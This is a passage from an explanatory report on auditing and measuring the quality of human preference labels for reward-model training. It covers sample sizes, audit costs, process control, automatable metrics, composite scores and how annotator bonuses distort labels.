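For a rate of 20% and a margin of three points, the required sample is 3.84 × 0.16/0.0009, or 683 pairs. The size of the dataset hardly matters, since a sample of 674 would be enough for 50,000 pairs and 683 for 50 million. Halving the margin requires sampling four times as many pairs.

Small audits give only rough estimates of the error rate. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) calculate that if 100 checks find 5% errors, the margin of error is about four percentage points. They warn that simple formulas like the one used for this margin work poorly for rates near zero, and recommend exact confidence intervals instead.

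Only about 34 of the 683 pairs will concern dangerous requests, so the estimate of their error rate will have a margin of 13 points. The developer therefore audits another 300 such pairs and reports their error rate separately, to within about 4.5 points.

The experts judge each pair without seeing the original label, since people tend to favour answers they have been shown. Afterwards they look at the label and say whether it is clearly wrong or defensible. Suppose they disagree with 137 of the 683 labels (20%) but call only 48 clearly wrong (7%, give or take two points). Reporting both figures separates clear errors from differences of taste and shows how often an expert would have chosen differently.

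### The price

| Addition | Work | Share of the labelling budget |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 1,500 judgements | 3.0% |
| Preparing gold pairs | Experts check 300 candidates | 3.0% |
| Answering gold pairs | 2,200 judgements | 4.4% |
| Repeats | 2,500 judgements | 5.0% |
| Overlaps | 5,000 judgements | 10.0% |
| Random audit | 683 expert checks | 6.8% |
| Safety audit | 300 expert checks | 3.0% |
| Total | | 35.2% |

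The same money would buy about 17,600 more pairs. At the rate of 1.1% per doubling that Shen and colleagues cite for summaries, those pairs would raise a reward model's accuracy by about half a point. Learning what is wrong with the other 50,000 pairs is worth giving up that small gain, if the developer acts on the results.

*Requirements for Data Quality Metrics*, by Heinrich, Hristova and colleagues, makes this a formal condition. A measure must be economically efficient, meaning that the better decisions it leads to are worth more than the cost of measuring and repairing. Suppose the random audit has a one in five chance of finding a fault that would waste $60,000 of training but could be repaired for $10,000. The expected gain is 0.2 × ($60,000 − $10,000), or $10,000, which is more than the audit's cost of $6,830. If the developer would train on the data whatever the audit found, the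 gain would be zero.

They set four other requirements:

- A measure needs a fixed minimum and maximum. Kappa fails this one, because its lowest possible value depends on how often annotators use each label.
- Equal differences in the score must mean the same thing anywhere on the scale.
- The settings and the score must be objective, reliable and valid.
- Scores for parts of the data must combine sensibly into a score for the whole.

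Label accuracy does not easily meet the second requirement if the score should reflect the value of the data, because in Gao and colleagues' simulation, ten more percentage points of label noise did far more damage above 40% noise than below 30%.

A measure can look reasonable and still fail badly. Heinrich and colleagues describe one that compares names letter by letter. It scores "Jefersonn" at 17% when the correct name is "Jefferson", but "Jones" at 20% when the correct name is "Adams". A company that mailed everyone whose name scored at least 20% would write to the wrong person and skip the one whose name was mistyped.

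### Inspecting the data or controlling the process

The developer could collect all 50,000 labels and then inspect them. Manufacturers learned to control the production process as well as inspect the product, and in the early 1990s Stuart Madnick and Richard Wang started a research programme at MIT to do the same for data. According to *A Progress Report From MIT Information Quality Conference*, the existing literature on quality management applied mainly to manufacturing. The programme repeats a cycle of four steps: define what quality means for the people who use the data, measure it, analyse the causes of faults, and improve the process.

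Suppose that in week six a software update cuts off the end of long responses for the 20 annotators who work on phones. The annotators answer 220 gold pairs a week and usually get 5% wrong. Chance alone would rarely push the error rate above 9.4% (three standard errors), so when it reaches 12%, the developer investigates. Relabelling one week's affected pairs costs 2% of the budget. If nobody noticed until the end of week ten, relabelling the 5,000 affected pairs would cost 10%. The final audit would include only about 68 of them, and the developer would have to think of comparing phones with computers to find the problem.

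Harvey and colleagues give a more basic reason to change the process. Developers can correct a label directly only if they know the right answer, and if they knew it for every pair, they wouldn't need annotators.

Early feedback seems to help. For *VQA Therapy* (2023), a dataset in which workers marked the parts of images that answer a question, the researchers reviewed ten random tasks from each of 20 workers and gave feedback where needed. Twelve workers passed the first review without problems, 18 passed the second and all 20 passed the third. After the first week, the researchers noticed hardly any issues. They had no comparison group, so some workers might have improved with practice alone.

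An inspector who only has to accept or reject a batch can often check fewer items than one who estimates its error rate. In sequential sampling, the inspector checks items one at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough to decide. Klie and colleagues simulated this on a dataset in which 6.4% of sentences had labelling errors. Their plan was meant to accept batches with 2% errors and reject those with 5%. It took 98 checks on average, compared with 288 or more to estimate the error rate.

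Almost any batch of preference labels would fail those thresholds if every disagreement with an expert counted as an error. The thresholds make sense for pairs with a checkable answer, such as two programs where only one runs.

Even with process control, the final audit is still necessary, because the weekly gold results can stay steady for all ten weeks if everyone slightly favours padded answers.

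### What a program can compute

Automating these checks would reduce the work they take. Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 measures from ISO/IEC 25024 and the 5259 series in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*. They class 27 as computable from the data alone. Another 22 need a parameter, such as a permitted range, which an expert can set or a program can learn from clean reference data. The rest need human judgement and can't be automated. The researchers wrote software for 20 of the 66 measures.

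Preference measures can be sorted the same way:

| What a program needs | Preference measures |
|---|---|
| The data alone | Missing fields, identical responses, agreement between annotators, repeat rate |
| Something from outside | Accuracy on gold pairs, coverage of a list of situations, match with a population, distance from the current policy |
| Human judgement | Whether the guidelines describe the intended quality, whether a disputed label is an error, what is missing from the list of situations |

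Annotators must make 2,500 extra judgements to provide the data for the repeat rate in the first row, though a program can then calculate the rate in a moment.

Jung and colleagues tested their software by adding errors to hospital records. One measure of accuracy checks whether each value is among those already seen in clean data. It detected typing errors, but when half the values in a column were swapped for others from the same column, its score fell by only 0.004. A flipped preference label is the same kind of error, because "Response 2 is better" is always a permitted value. Other measures detected the swaps, some by using rules that link columns, but preference labels have few such rules. One measure's score rose as the data got worse, because it gives unique values a higher score and typing errors create them.

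### One score or several

A manager with many datasets can't study a dozen measures for each. A single number can go into a contract, show a trend and help set a price. Dokic and Stein reviewed 15 data quality indices and proposed another for data markets, where firms hesitate to share data partly because nobody knows what the data are worth. Jung and colleagues also find long quality reports hard to interpret and suggest weighted averages, but they warn that too much merging makes the result hard to understand.

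Consider two datasets with the same average:

| Measure | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on gold pairs | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Repeat rate | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Coverage of situations | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Freshness | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Dataset A has careful labels but covers few of the situations the model will face, so it needs new prompts. Dataset B covers those situations, but its labels are careless, so it needs new annotators or better guidelines. A manager who sees only the score of 0.80 can't tell which of these fixes to pay for.

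The average scores of datasets A and B tie only because the measures are scaled differently. Guessing scores 0.5 on the first two measures, and the others have no equivalent baseline. Rescaling those two so that guessing scores zero gives dataset A an average of 0.78 and dataset B 0.65.

Managers can get a simple answer without averaging the measures. The developer sets a minimum for each measure, and the dataset passes only if it meets them all. The manager then sees a result such as "fails on coverage", which is as short as a number and shows what to fix. A weighted score is easier to defend when it forecasts one behaviour, such as sycophancy, and the weights come from training experiments.

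### Paying people by the measure

A measure of data quality can stop working when it determines annotators' pay. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer the longer of two answers and 20% prefer the shorter. If everyone is honest, two annotators agree 68% of the time. Once the developer pays a bonus for agreeing with a colleague, an annotator who prefers the shorter answer would earn it 20% of the time by being honest, but 80% of the time by guessing what the majority will say. If everyone reports the majority's preference, agreement rises to 100% and the minority's preference disappears from the data.

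Other bonuses have similar problems. Annotators can earn a bonus for consistency by always choosing the longer answer. A team judged by how often its annotators agree can raise that rate by deleting the pairs they disagree on, which may be the ones that matter most.

Bonuses for gold pairs are safer because those pairs have a right answer, but tying the bonus to a pass mark weakens the incentive to work carefully. Liu, Cai and colleagues show that as the number of gold questions grows, careful annotators become almost certain to pass, so they can save effort by working just well enough. Adding questions therefore helps much less than one would expect from ordinary statistics. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare a pass mark with pay that rises steadily with the score. In their model, checking 100 items instead of 25 reduces the loss from imperfect monitoring by a factor of about 2.4 with a pass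 mark and 4 with steadily rising pay.

*A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes a payment scheme that lets workers skip questions. Each correct answer to a hidden control question multiplies the payment, and each skipped one reduces it. The aim is to make honesty the best-paid strategy. No such scheme can directly reward an honest opinion about which of two poems is more moving, since there is no right answer to check it against.

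The developer in the example pays annotators a bonus that rises with gold accuracy and uses the repeats and overlaps only to study the data. The expert audit doesn't affect anyone's pay either, and the experts choose its pairs at random after the labelling is finished, so annotators have no reason to change their answers to suit the audit.
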